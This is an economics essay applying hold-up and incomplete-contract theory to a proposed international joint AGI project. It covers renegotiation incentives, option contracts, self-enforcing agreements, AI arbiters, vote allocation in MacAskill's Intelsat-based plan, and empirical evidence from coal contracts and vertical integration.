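A member that foresees hold-up may invest less in the project. Suppose A could spend 10 on adapting its training software to the project's chips, and this would raise the project's value from 100 to 116. Together, the members would gain 6. But A pays the 10 now, and they bargain over the 116 later. If the work changes neither side's disagreement payoff, Nash's formula gives A only half of the increase, which is 8. A would lose 2 by investing, so it doesn't invest, and the members forgo the gain of 6.

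Klein notes that theorists often assume a half share, as here. With that share, A makes only investments that raise the project's value by at least twice their cost.

A may also choose a worse investment because it is less specific. Suppose A could spend the same 10 on more general software that raises the project's value by only 12 but also raises A's own disagreement payoff by 10. A's share then rises by (12 + 10)/2 = 11, so it makes a profit of 1. Together the members gain only 2, whereas the specialised software would have gained them 6. Klein and colleagues expected this kind of choice from parties that want to avoid being locked in. The specialised software might instead be worth 16 to B even if A left. B's disagreement payoff would then rise by as much as the project's value, and A's share would not rise.

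The result can be different under the outside-option principle. If B could get 60 by leaving, it would get 60 from the project whether the project was worth 100 or 116. A would keep the whole gain of 16, so it would make the investment. This is why the skipper in de Meza and Lockwood's example did more research when the chef owned the yacht.

B could also solve the problem by paying half the cost. Each side would then spend 5, receive 8 and gain 3. Cost sharing works well for contributions B can check, such as a delivery of chips. It is harder for B to know whether A has sent its best researchers or shared its most useful data, and a nervous member would probably withhold those first. Klein argues that firms reduce the loss by designing contracts that make hold-up less likely, so the simple calculation may overstate the loss.

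### Spending on independence

Members can also waste resources in the opposite way, by spending on independence only to bargain better. Klein and colleagues gave the example of a publisher that keeps standby facilities it would not otherwise want, in case the press owner demands better terms.

Suppose A spends 3 on a standby programme that raises its disagreement payoff from 5 to 17. If B reopens the terms, A gets 33.5 instead of 27.5, or 30.5 after paying for the programme. The project is still worth 100, so A's extra 6 comes entirely from B, and the 3 it spent adds nothing to that value. B can respond by spending 3 to raise its own disagreement payoff from 50 to 62. The shares then return to 27.5 and 72.5, and both members are 3 worse off than if neither had spent. Neither will stop on its own, because it would save 3 but lose 6 from its share.

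If the outside-option principle holds, a standby programme worth 17 doesn't improve A's terms unless A can use it while the dispute continues. A would therefore have a reason to keep the programme running, which probably costs more than mothballing it.

Building at home can cost more for a similar reason. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the same data centre would take almost 18 months longer to open in Germany than in the United States. By their estimate of the cost of delay, this would reduce its lifetime value by roughly 8%. They also suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing power could do significant harm to others if it could credibly take that share offline. Some governments might think such leverage worth 8%. They would also get benefits such as tax revenue and protection against being cut off in a crisis, so not all of the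 8% would be wasted.

Even spending that only improves A's bargaining position can be worthwhile if A would otherwise refuse to join. With the standby programme, A ends up with 30.5, more than the 30 it could make alone, so it would sign even if it were certain B would reopen the terms. The two would then keep 17 of the 20 that cooperation adds, provided B didn't build up its own position in response.

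## Whether a written agreement can rule out renegotiation

A clause saying that the terms are final would not rule out renegotiation, even if A obtained it before dismantling its programme. A and B can cancel any clause they have both signed, and a court will normally enforce their latest agreement. B therefore only has to get A to sign a new agreement.

A might sign because B can penalize a refusal without breaking any of the terms. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine can deliver high-ash coal and demand a high price for switching to a cleaner kind. Similarly, a host could pay A its full share but give A's researchers the slowest machines.

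Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, asked whether parties could fill such gaps with a procedure for revising the price. They found that the parties' freedom to cancel the contract and negotiate another severely limits what the procedure can do. In their model, a court can't tell whether the seller refused to deliver or the buyer refused to accept. A court could have the same problem with a joint AI project if a training run stalled and the host blamed the visiting engineers, while they blamed the host's power supply.

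Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, suggested a stricter clause that might work better. It voids any second contract and lets whichever party reports it first collect a large penalty from the other. If the penalty is 20 and B presses A to accept 27.5 instead of 40, neither can safely sign, because the other could then report the new contract and collect 20.

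The parties might get around the clause by trading through a middleman, as Hart pointed out to Maskin and Tirole. The clause would also block changes that everyone wants, such as the revised training thresholds that Scher and colleagues expect. It wouldn't stop changes that the agreement itself allows, such as treaty amendments passed by a supermajority vote in MacAskill's plan.

### An option contract, step by step

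Another approach is to leave the parties less to bargain over. In the previous section, A decided against spending 10 to adapt its software because it expected to get only half of the benefit of 16. Suppose now that the whole benefit goes to B, and that A and B sign an option contract in advance that lets B install the software for 13 after seeing it.

If A does the work, B pays 13 for software worth 16 and gains 3, and A also gains 3 after its costs. If A doesn't do the work, the software is worthless, so B doesn't install it and A gets nothing. A therefore has a reason to do the work. Any price between 10 and 16 would have a similar effect, and a court only has to check whether B installed the software, not how good it is.

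B might try to reopen the price by refusing to pay more than 8. If B has only one chance to install the software, A can ignore the threat, because B would rather pay 13 than go without. If B can install the software at any time, B might leave the option unused and hope to bargain from scratch. Watson and Wignall found that either outcome is possible in some of these cases, but a contract whose price changes over time can guarantee the better one.

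The contract works less well if A decides whether to deliver. If delivery costs A nothing, any positive price gives it a reason to deliver even worthless software. If the price is zero, A can get at most 8 by bargaining, which doesn't cover its costs. Watson and Wignall compare a client deciding whether to use a designer's new logo with an advertising agency deciding whether to put up its own billboard design. A court can learn something about quality from the client's decision but not from the agency's.

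A seller whose investment lowers its own costs can hold the option to deliver. *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) changed Moore and Hart's model so that courts could verify delivery. The buyer pays the seller a fixed sum, plus k if the seller chooses to deliver. If delivery costs c, the seller gets the fixed sum plus either k − c or zero, whichever is larger.

The University of Helsinki's lecture notes *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005) explain that the choice of k determines how much the seller invests. If k is very low, the seller gains little from cutting its costs and invests too little. If k is very high, it invests too much, because lower costs increase its income even when the good isn't worth producing. At some level in between, it invests the right amount. The buyer keeps the rest of the value, so it also has good reason to invest.

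For *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz ran a laboratory experiment with 490 participants whose investments benefited the other party. They understood standard theory to predict that contracts would be useless if people could renegotiate, but they found that option contracts significantly improved incentives to invest.

For a joint AI project, options would suit deliveries of chips or software better than votes on the AI's goals because, as Maskin and Tirole note, the parties in models of this kind know in advance which good they should trade.

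### Setting a default in advance

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey proposed in 1994 that the contract should shape the renegotiation. The contract would set a default trade, which a court would enforce if the parties agreed on nothing else, and would give one party all the bargaining power.

Suppose the default is the original 40–60 split. A's disagreement payoff is then 40 and B's is 60, so A gets (100 + 40 − 60)/2 = 40 in any renegotiation. B gains nothing by reopening the terms, even though A has dismantled its programme. If a change of plan later raised the project's value to 116, whoever had the bargaining power would get the extra 16.

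Hart explains how a contract could assign bargaining power. In his example, the contract lets only the power plant make offers and makes the mine pay a heavy penalty for any counter-offer. With a firm deadline, the plant can offer barely more than the mine's costs and wait, because at the last moment the mine does better by accepting than by refusing. However, people in experiments often reject such low offers, and Hart knows of few real contracts that assign bargaining power.

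### Whether unforeseen events matter

Members can hardly write a default for events that nobody has thought of. Maskin and Tirole argued that this need not matter, because rational parties who plan ahead must already have some idea of their possible payoffs and how likely each one is. The parties can therefore write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. In principle, members could agree on how to divide the value of their AI without knowing what it will be able to do.

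The parties would still need a way to stop each other lying about costs and benefits. Hart describes one, based on Maskin and Tirole's work. Suppose A supplies a service to the project at a cost of 10. B knows this but can't prove it in court, and A claims that the cost is 14. B can accept A's figure or challenge it by naming 10. If B challenges, A pays a fine of 50 to a third party and then chooses whether to supply the service at 12. A would lose money at that price if its cost were really 14, so agreeing to supply shows that it lied, and B receives the 50. If A refuses, B pays a fine of 50 for a false challenge. Because A would gain 2 by supplying at 12, it expects B to catch it if it lies, so it tells the truth.

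Renegotiation can undermine these fines, because A and B would rather share the money than give it to an outsider. Maskin and Tirole acknowledged that A might then profit by making a valid challenge fail. They proposed replacing B's fine with a gamble. If A doesn't mind risk but B does, A gains nothing on average from tossing a coin with B for 1,000, but B would pay to avoid the toss, so the gamble punishes B for a false challenge without rewarding A. The proof allows payments of any size, but no government could promise unlimited payments. The general argument also assumes that events don't change the relative value of money to the two parties, and a war might well change it.

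Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to make the idea of incomplete contracts rigorous. In this model and a similar one by Ilya Segal, the parties might trade any of many goods, but only one turns out to be worth trading. Maskin and Tirole accept that the best contract in such a complex setting can be no contract at all. The result holds only if neither party minds risk, no third party can collect fines, and the parties can always renegotiate after any agreed procedure has ended. Hart later called these assumptions strong and was uncomfortable with them.

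The assumption about renegotiation seems realistic for an AI project that has no end date. Göller's *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* cites Watson's finding that contracts can achieve the most if the parties cannot renegotiate, less if they can renegotiate before using a mechanism like the one above, and the least if they can renegotiate after using it.

Small doubts can also defeat the mechanism. It relies on common knowledge, meaning that both parties know the facts, know that the other knows them, and so on. Hart cites 2012 work by Aghion and colleagues showing that the mechanism isn't robust to small departures from this condition. Suppose B has estimated A's cost at 10 but knows its estimates are occasionally wrong. If A announces 14, either A is lying or the estimate is wrong. If B expects A to be honest, it will assume its estimate is wrong and not challenge the announcement, so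 A can lie safely. Members of an AI project would probably have larger doubts about each other's costs and capabilities.

Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's article, Hart knew of no real contract that used such a mechanism. He concluded that people are not fully rational, and turned to the idea that a contract shapes what the parties consider fair. He tested this idea in an experiment with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder. Buyers could offer sellers either a fixed price of about 10 or a range from 10 to 16, within which the buyer would later set the price. Fully rational buyers would choose the range, because it allows trade even if the seller's costs rise to 16. But fixed prices were more profitable, because sellers often retaliated when a buyer who had offered a range paid them less than it could have.

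If governments react similarly, exact terms may be worth having even if no court will enforce them, because B would know that A might retaliate against a cut, for example by sending weaker researchers.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

These contracts mostly rely on a court. Two companies in the same country can usually go to one, but the United States and China have no higher power to enforce their agreements, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out. If B ignores the default split and nobody can impose it, the disagreement payoffs are again 5 for A and 50 for B.

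An agreement can hold without a court if every party does better by keeping it. B will keep the terms if its one-time gain from reopening them is less than the discounted value of continued cooperation. Suppose that the project produces 100 every year. If B reopens the terms, it gets 72.5 instead of 60 for one year, a gain of 12.5. Its partners then stop cooperating, and B makes 50 a year alone instead of 60. If δ is the weight B gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, B keeps the terms when

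12.5 < 10 × δ/(1 − δ)

This is true if δ is above about 0.56. If B gives next year's payoff 90% of the weight of this year's (δ = 0.9), continued cooperation is worth 90 to it, more than 12.5.

However, A may not be able to carry out its side of the punishment. It gets 5 if it stops cooperating and 27.5 if it accepts B's new terms. If A accepts, B gains 12.5 a year, which is worth 125 in total when δ is 0.9. To deter B, its other partners would have to reduce its payoff by about 14 a year, starting the following year. They might do this if they feared the same treatment, but they would need something B still wanted. B's reputation therefore protects A best while B still needs partners who have kept their own programmes.

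Forethought gives three conditions for two great powers to sustain this kind of cooperation. Each must be able to observe the other's capabilities, both must care enough about the future, and no single breach can be decisive. The SALT and START nuclear arms treaties met the need for observation with satellites and on-site inspections. Forethought warns that the key technologies for a decisive AI lead might be easier to build up in secret.

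### How a decisive lead changes B's choice

A decisive strategic advantage would be a lead large enough for one power to take control of nearly all future resources. If a country could gain one by breaking an agreement, the threat of sanctions and a bad reputation would no longer deter it. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100, so both would agree to take 5,000 each. But once one country is confident of winning, it can expect to double its share by breaking the agreement.

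In the running example, a much smaller lead can make reopening the terms worthwhile. Suppose B learns to make 59 alone instead of 50, while the project is still worth 100. B now loses only 1 a year if cooperation ends, so with δ at 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9 to B instead of 90. Its gain from reopening the terms rises from 12.5 to 17 because its disagreement payoff is higher. That gain exceeds the 9 B would lose if its partners never worked with it again, so B does better by reopening the terms.

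The prospect of a lead can also weaken cooperation. If B can still make only 50 alone but sees more than about a 38% chance each year that it will stop needing partners, it should take the 12.5 now.

Continuing trade has the opposite effect. Suppose that B needs A's chipmaking machines every year and could earn only 30 without them. If B reopened the terms, it would gain 2.5 once and lose 30 in every later year, so it would keep the terms even if it valued a payoff next year at only 8% of the same payoff this year. The protection lasts until B can make the machines itself or buy them elsewhere.

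Members could also agree on terms for a fixed period. Forethought suggests a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and cites the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years. An expiry date limits how long a bad agreement can last. But whoever is stronger when the agreement expires can demand better terms, and both sides may race to be stronger by then. MacAskill's interim arrangement would expire no later than five years after AGI, when one member's lead could be especially large.

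### AI systems as judges and enforcers

AI systems might fill some gaps in an agreement. For deals between individuals, Forethought proposes that the parties agree in advance on an AI model to act as arbiter, and on the wording and date of the question they will put to it. They could also require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. Members of a joint project could use a similar procedure for events that their treaty doesn't mention. They would settle the details later, as Maskin and Tirole suggested, but with an AI judge in place of fines and challenges. B could still ignore the ruling unless something made it comply.

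Forethought therefore also considers AI enforcement. Each country could install AI systems that would damage its own side if it broke the agreement, or systems that would retaliate in proportion to a breach by the other side. The countries could also jointly build an impartial military force controlled by AI systems. In the example, a system that caught B 80% of the time would have to impose a loss of at least 15.6 on B to cancel out a one-time gain of 12.5.

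The main difficulty would be trusting the enforcer, because a country might not be able to verify what its rival's enforcement system would do. Forethought hopes that joint design could make a shared enforcer easy to verify and hard to tamper with, but thinks leaders might find the idea too strange or untested. It is unsure whether any mix of these methods would work for a deal this large, though it is more hopeful than not.

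In a joint project, the enforcer might also run on the host's chips, so A would need secure hardware to stop the host from switching it off or altering it. A would need protection from the other members' votes too, because if a supermajority could change the enforcer, as it could change the AI's goals in MacAskill's plan, members who wanted to cut A's share could vote to change the enforcer first.

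## Who controls what the agreement leaves open

In Grossman and Hart's theory, whoever owns an asset decides everything about it that the agreement leaves open. Hart and Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) defines ownership solely as the power to keep other people from using the asset. An owner can decide, for example, who works on a machine or who sees a client list.

Owning something in this sense is different from having a claim on its profits. A firm can get a share of another firm's profits by contract, so it needs to buy the other firm only if it wants control. A member of a joint AI project could likewise be entitled to 40% of the profits but have no power to stop anyone from using the AI.

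### How ownership affects bargaining and investment

In Hart and Moore's model, people first make investments in their skills that no contract can specify. Later they see what everyone has done and bargain over the proceeds. Any group that controls an asset can use it and exclude everyone else, so a person's bargaining power depends on who needs them and which assets those people control. Hart and Moore divide the proceeds by imagining that people join the group in every possible order and giving each person the average amount they add. For two parties, this gives the same split as Nash's formula.

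Each party invests too little because others get some of the benefit. Changing who owns an asset can reduce the problem, but it often strengthens one party's incentive to invest while weakening another's.

Hart and Moore also use a yacht with a chef and a skipper, but they add a rich customer. The chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef splits the 240 three ways and gets only 80, so he doesn't learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef bargains only with the customer and gets 120, which covers his costs. If the skipper can make a similar investment, the customer is the best owner even though he invests nothing.

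Hart and Moore drew several general conclusions. If only one party invests, it should own everything. If an asset is useless without a particular party, that party should own it. Assets that are useless without each other should have the same owner. An outsider who contributes nothing should have no control, because giving them control would only add another person to bargain with.

### Why a shared veto discourages investment

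They also concluded that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. If A and B both have one, neither can use the asset without the other, so the asset doesn't strengthen either side in a dispute. Giving it to A alone would increase A's incentive to invest without reducing B's, because B already needed A's consent.

The same method can compare voting rules. Suppose nine equal members share an asset, any member can do without any other, and a member's investment pays only if it belongs to a group that controls the asset. Each member then keeps this much of the return on its own investment:

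| Who can use the asset | Share of the return the investor keeps |
|---|---|
| One owner | 100% for the owner, 50% for each of the others |
| Any five of the nine | 56% |
| Any six of the nine | 44% |
| Only all nine together | 11% |

Under unanimity, a member that spent 10 on work worth 16 would get back less than 2. A two-thirds rule does better than unanimity but worse than a simple majority, because neither side can use the asset when the members split five to four.

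Hart and Moore's argument against vetoes assumes that people invest in their own skills. They acknowledged that the argument may fail when people invest in the asset itself. If two people build something together and one of them owns it, the other has little reason to work on it. Much of the work on a frontier AI model is investment in the asset itself, because the results end up in the weights.

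### A veto over the weights

After A dismantled its programme, its disagreement payoff was 5 and B's was 50, so A got only 27.5 in a renegotiation. Now suppose the project's weights will run only if both members agree. B can no longer carry on alone with the shared AI, so its disagreement payoff falls to 25. A renegotiation would then give A (100 + 5 − 25)/2 = 40 and B 60, the split they originally agreed, so B gains nothing by reopening the terms.

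The veto may reduce B's investment in the project. Suppose B can spend 10 on work that raises the project's value by 16 and would also raise B's disagreement payoff by 12 if B could use the weights alone. Without the veto, B's share rises by (16 + 12)/2 = 14, so B does the work. With the veto, B's share rises by only 16/2 = 8, so B doesn't do the work and the members forgo a net gain of 16 − 10 = 6. Accepting this loss is reasonable if A would otherwise refuse to join, because the two would then lose the 20 that cooperation adds.

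A veto may give A more reason to invest. If A spends 7 on improving the shared model, and the improvement is worth 16 to B even without A, then A gains nothing from it unless A has a veto. The veto stops B from using the improved model alone, so A's share rises by 8, which is more than A spent. The veto might therefore encourage the other parties to invest, even though it discourages the host from doing so.

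The veto restores the agreed split only because it lowers B's disagreement payoff by 25, the same amount A lost by dismantling. If B could still make 35 alone, A would get 35. If B could make only 5, the two would split the project equally, and A would have a reason to reopen the terms. B might also point out that under the outside-option principle, a dispute that stops the AI for both sides leads to an equal split anyway. B could reasonably ask for something in return for accepting a veto.

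### Joint ownership in long relationships

Members of an AI project would deal with each other for years, which can make joint ownership more attractive. According to *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership* (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2002), the ownership arrangement that works worst in a single deal provides the harshest punishment if someone stops cooperating, but it also makes cheating most tempting. She found joint ownership best when investment is inelastic, meaning that it responds little to incentives.

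In the example, if cooperation ended, B would lose only 10 a year if it could still use the weights alone. With the mutual veto, it would lose 35 a year, as its income would fall from 60 to 25. Here the veto also removes B's temptation to reopen the terms, although B might still be tempted to do less work.

Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, reached a similar conclusion from a different assumption. In their model, partners who fall out separate and have to haggle over whatever they own together, whereas in Halonen-Akatwijuka's they keep dealing with each other on worse terms. Because haggling is costly, patient partners who own more things jointly have more reason to stay together. Blonski and Herbold gave Brexit as an example of how costly it can be.

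Joint ownership can also help in a single deal by making preparations for a break less useful. In Blonski and Herbold's example, a partnership produces 14, and one partner can spend 3 to make an asset more valuable to outsiders. If he owns the asset, this raises his outside payoff to 12, and he gets 12 + (14 − 12)/2 − 3 = 10. That is more than he would get from any other choice, but the partnership makes only 11 after the cost. If the partners own the asset jointly, the same spending raises his outside payoff only to 4, so he is better off not spending, and the partnership keeps the full 14. A veto over a shared AI could similarly discourage members from preparing to take it over.

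### Weights, chips and staff

Weights and compute are useless without each other, so Hart and Moore's theory suggests giving both to one member. Giving both to B would be a mistake for A. If A controlled the weights and B the chips, each would in effect have a veto. But B's machines must load the weights to run the model, and B might keep a copy. MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, gives ownership of the models to the project as a whole. That could help in court but would not physically stop a host such as B from using its copy.

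Unlike weights, a chip can be in only one place. A could not stop B from using chips in B's own data centre. If A kept the same chips at home, it could stop B from using them, though they might be worth less there.

Hart's 2009 paper gives another reason to care where assets are, which is that their value may change after signing. A party is safer if its outside option rises along with the value of the deal. If progress in AI doubled the project's value to 200, A's 40% would be worth 80. If A still had its programme and both members' disagreement payoffs doubled as well, to 60 and 100, Nash's formula would also give A 80. But if B's payoff doubled and A's stayed at 5, A would get only 52.5 in a renegotiation. B would gain 27.5 by reopening the terms, more than twice what it would have gained before the project's value doubled.

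Nobody can own researchers, but whoever owns the equipment they need has some influence over them. Hart and Moore argued that workers act partly in the interest of whoever controls their access to an asset, because they will have to bargain with that person later. A's researchers might try to please B if they could do their best work only on B's computers. The researchers would protect A better if the project needed them to continue. In the extreme case where every party is indispensable to every asset, ownership makes no difference. AI that could do the researchers' work would remove the protection they give A.

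### The document that sets the AI's goals

The AI's goals affect every member, including those that contribute nothing to the project. A safe AI shares some features with what economists call a public good. People benefit from a public good whether or not they pay for it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others.

Besley and Ghatak argued in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* that the party that values a public good most should own it, even if someone else does all the investing. In their example, a government can spend 2 on a school improvement that is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity. If the government owns the school, the charity benefits whether or not it pays, so it pays nothing and the government doesn't invest. If the charity owns the school but can't complete the improvement without the government, they have to agree before anyone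 benefits. They split the total value of 6 equally, so the government receives 3 and makes a profit of 1 by investing.

By this argument, the member that cares most about safety should control the AI's goals, even if the host does the research. That member could then withhold approval until the host agreed to do more safety work, and might pay for some of that work. Besley and Ghatak also found that joint ownership can be better still if the party that cares less makes the more important investment. If the host does most of the work and cares less about safety than its partners, their finding would favour a mutual veto.

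Besley and Ghatak noted an important exception when the parties disagree about what the good should be like, for example whether a school should be religious. The owner will then choose the design it prefers, which gives the other party less reason to contribute. Members that disagree about whom the AI should be loyal to might have the same problem. In *Incomplete Contracts and Optimal Ownership of Public Goods*, Schmitz showed that the result also depends on Besley and Ghatak's assumption that the parties have equal bargaining power and so split the gains equally. With other splits, either party could be the better owner, however much each values the good.

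### Votes in MacAskill's plan

In MacAskill's plan, votes are allocated by equity. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, and countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models, share 10%. Later members can buy the remaining 23%, but companies that do so get no votes.

The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority for a list of major decisions, including limits on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, which company develops it, and treaty amendments. A simple majority decides everything else, so the United States can make those decisions alone. In Hart and Moore's terms, it holds most of the residual control rights. The list doesn't mention the project's budget or changes to the computing threshold above which members need permission to train a model, so the United States could apparently decide both alone.

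For a major decision, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. If all eight other founders agree, the total is 67%, a third of a point more than necessary. The eight average nearly two points each, so if one of them disagreed, the United States would usually need votes from elsewhere. But it could do without all eight if enough other countries bought shares and supported it. The eight can't block a major decision by themselves, because that takes more than a third of the votes and they have 15%.

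MacAskill's summary of the plan protects them better than his draft treaty does. In the summary, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, a condition the draft treaty leaves out. Two thirds is six of the nine, so any four founders could block a major decision.

It is also unclear whether the two-thirds rule for amending the treaty counts shares without votes. If it doesn't, and companies hold the 23% or nobody has bought it yet, the United States has 52 of the 77 points that count, or 67.5%, and could amend the treaty alone. If the rule counts all equity, the United States would need another 14.7 points, and the other founders could together block an amendment.

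| Rule for major decisions | Can the United States pass them alone? | Can the other eight founders block them? |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes; countries hold the 23% | No | No |
| Two thirds of votes; the 23% has no votes | Yes | No |
| Two thirds of all equity; the 23% has no votes | No | Yes, together |
| Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | No | Yes, any four |

The table assumes that countries in good standing can vote with their 10%, but the draft treaty mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit for members. If the 10% has no votes either, the United States has almost 78% of the votes. If the rule counts all equity, nearly every founder has a veto. Founders would want to settle both questions before closing their programmes.

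### Why Intelsat's renegotiation went against the United States

MacAskill based his plan on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 under interim agreements. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Each country's votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic.

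Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%, which the United States couldn't get without some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so European countries could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

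The members began to negotiate permanent agreements in 1969. The agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Comsat, the American company that had managed the system, lost that role after a transition lasting until 1979. The agreements also gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

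The United States, the strongest member, did worse because it had accepted this in advance. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology wasn't good enough. They accepted temporary American control in return for a promise to renegotiate, and everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. The members also had free access to the project's inventions and technical data, which presumably helped them catch up. The United States tried to extend the interim period as long as possible.

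The United States most wanted a quick success in the space race and control over early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and it got both. By 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent, and American influence over later decisions mattered less. This was not hold-up, because the United States had traded its later influence for something it valued more.

A joint AI project might not repeat this pattern. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if it expects its dominance to grow. In the running example, if A learned enough from the project to make 25 alone instead of 5, it would get 37.5 in a renegotiation. If B instead learned enough to make 60 alone, A would get 22.5. Members that have promised not to train frontier models would probably find it harder to catch up than European satellite engineers did.

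### Votes and the host's physical control

Votes protect a member only if they change what the members can do in a disagreement. Suppose A has enough votes to block a cut in its share, but B has the weights and the chips. B can ignore the vote and run the AI without A, so A would still do better by accepting 27.5 than by insisting on its rights.

Intelsat's members had some physical control as well as votes. They could own the earth stations on their territory, and the satellites could not serve a country that had no station. The United States therefore needed other governments to build stations or let American companies build them.

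In MacAskill's plan, half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half on the territory of other founders. If the American government seized its half, it could use all of it alone, whereas the other founders would have to act together to use theirs. MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres after the project creates AGI. His summary therefore gives every founder's leaders access to kill switches and divides the encrypted weights among the founders, but the draft treaty contains neither safeguard. Without them, the other founders' protection would depend heavily on whether the American government obeyed the vote.

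In their 2009 book *Contracting States*, the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt applied the theory of incomplete contracts to arrangements in which states share control over territory and facilities, such as American military bases abroad. They distinguished the right to use an asset from the right to control it. A country that builds a base on foreign soil has a right to use it, but the host can demand better terms once the base is built, even if the host is small and the builder is a superpower. In a joint AI project, the host might also be the strongest member, which would leave its partners with fewer ways to resist such demands.

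### Selling shares instead of pooling programmes

A proposal called the open global investment model would use company law instead of a new international organisation. One or more AI companies, probably American, would sell shares to investors around the world, including the governments of rival countries. Different classes of share could carry different numbers of votes, and a cap, such as 20%, might limit what any one country could own. The argument is that courts and investors have long experience protecting property rights, while a new institution for AI would be untested.

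Foreign shareholders would still worry that the host government might seize a very successful company. Under the proposal, the government would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares, and could write these promises into laws and treaties. The company could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that the host would gain less by seizing the rest. Influential people in the host country would also own shares, which would give them reasons to oppose expropriation.

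These measures make seizure less attractive, but the host would keep considerable control without seizing anything. It could still restrict exports or ban a product on safety grounds, so a foreign government with a large shareholding might be unable to buy the company's best AI. Hart and Moore's distinction between profits and control applies here, because the shares would entitle the foreign government to dividends but would not let it keep the AI running in a dispute.

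The model's main advantage for a country like A is that buying shares doesn't require it to close its own programme. If A kept the ability to make 30 alone, the host could take its investment but could not use A's dependence to demand more. But because countries could keep their own programmes, the model would not by itself stop them from racing to build AGI. To stop the race, they would also have to agree to close those programmes, and A would again have to ask what it could fall back on if the others changed the terms.

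## How strong the evidence for hold-up is: firms, experiments and trade

Whether B would reopen the terms depends on how people, firms and governments behave. Economists have gathered evidence on three claims: that parties protect themselves when their investments are specific to one partner, that partners take advantage of each other when they can, and that fear of this makes people invest less. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, a firm that buys its supplier may be protecting itself, but the purchase doesn't show that the supplier would have reopened the terms, or that either of them had been investing too little.

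### How firms protect themselves

A coal mine and a power station next to it have few convenient alternatives to trading with each other, so their contracts are a good place to look for protection against hold-up. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. He found that the parties made longer commitments at signing when the deal depended more on investments specific to the relationship.

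*The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin* (Kerkvliet and Shogren, 2001) found a similar pattern in one American coal region. Contracts were longer when mines had made specific investments in their reserves and when utilities had invested in coal-specific generating units, though not every result fitted the theory. The average length of coal contracts fell from around 14 years in the early 1980s to eight in the 1990s, according to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*.

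One weakness of these correlations is that the parties choose their investments and contracts together. A utility might build next to a mine because it already has a long contract, rather than sign a long contract because it plans to build there. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, reduced this problem by using a change the parties had not chosen, the US Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990. Kacker compared how contracts affected by the law changed over time with how unaffected contracts changed, and still found wide support for the prediction that contracts depend on specificity.

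Firms can also protect themselves through vertical integration, in which one firm owns both the supplier and the customer. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, listed 25 results, some from the same study, on whether specific investments make integration more likely. An effect is significant here if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

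| Kind of specificity | Results | Significantly more integration | Significantly less | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Human | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Dedicated assets | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Site | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Timing | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| General measures | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 18 | 1 | 6 |

Lafontaine and Slade called the weight of the evidence overwhelming, though they had several reservations about the methods. Many measures come from managers' own answers, such as a rating of a part's specificity from one to ten. Most studies compare firms at a single point in time, so they have the same problem as the coal correlations. Specificity should cause trouble only when the contract is incomplete, and few studies tested the two together, though those that did supported the theory.

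The evidence is weakest for site specificity, which would tie the foreign owners of a data centre to its host country. Even so, the survey gives good reason to think that firms protect specific investments. It doesn't show how often their partners would have exploited those investments, and it mostly measures protection through mergers, which states can't use. Researchers still rely heavily on Williamson's approach, the main framework of a recent review in *Vertical Integration* (Joskow, 2025).

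### Why the theory of ownership has less support

Williamson's theory predicts that the more two firms would lose by parting, the more likely they are to merge. In Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, the prediction depends on whose investment matters.

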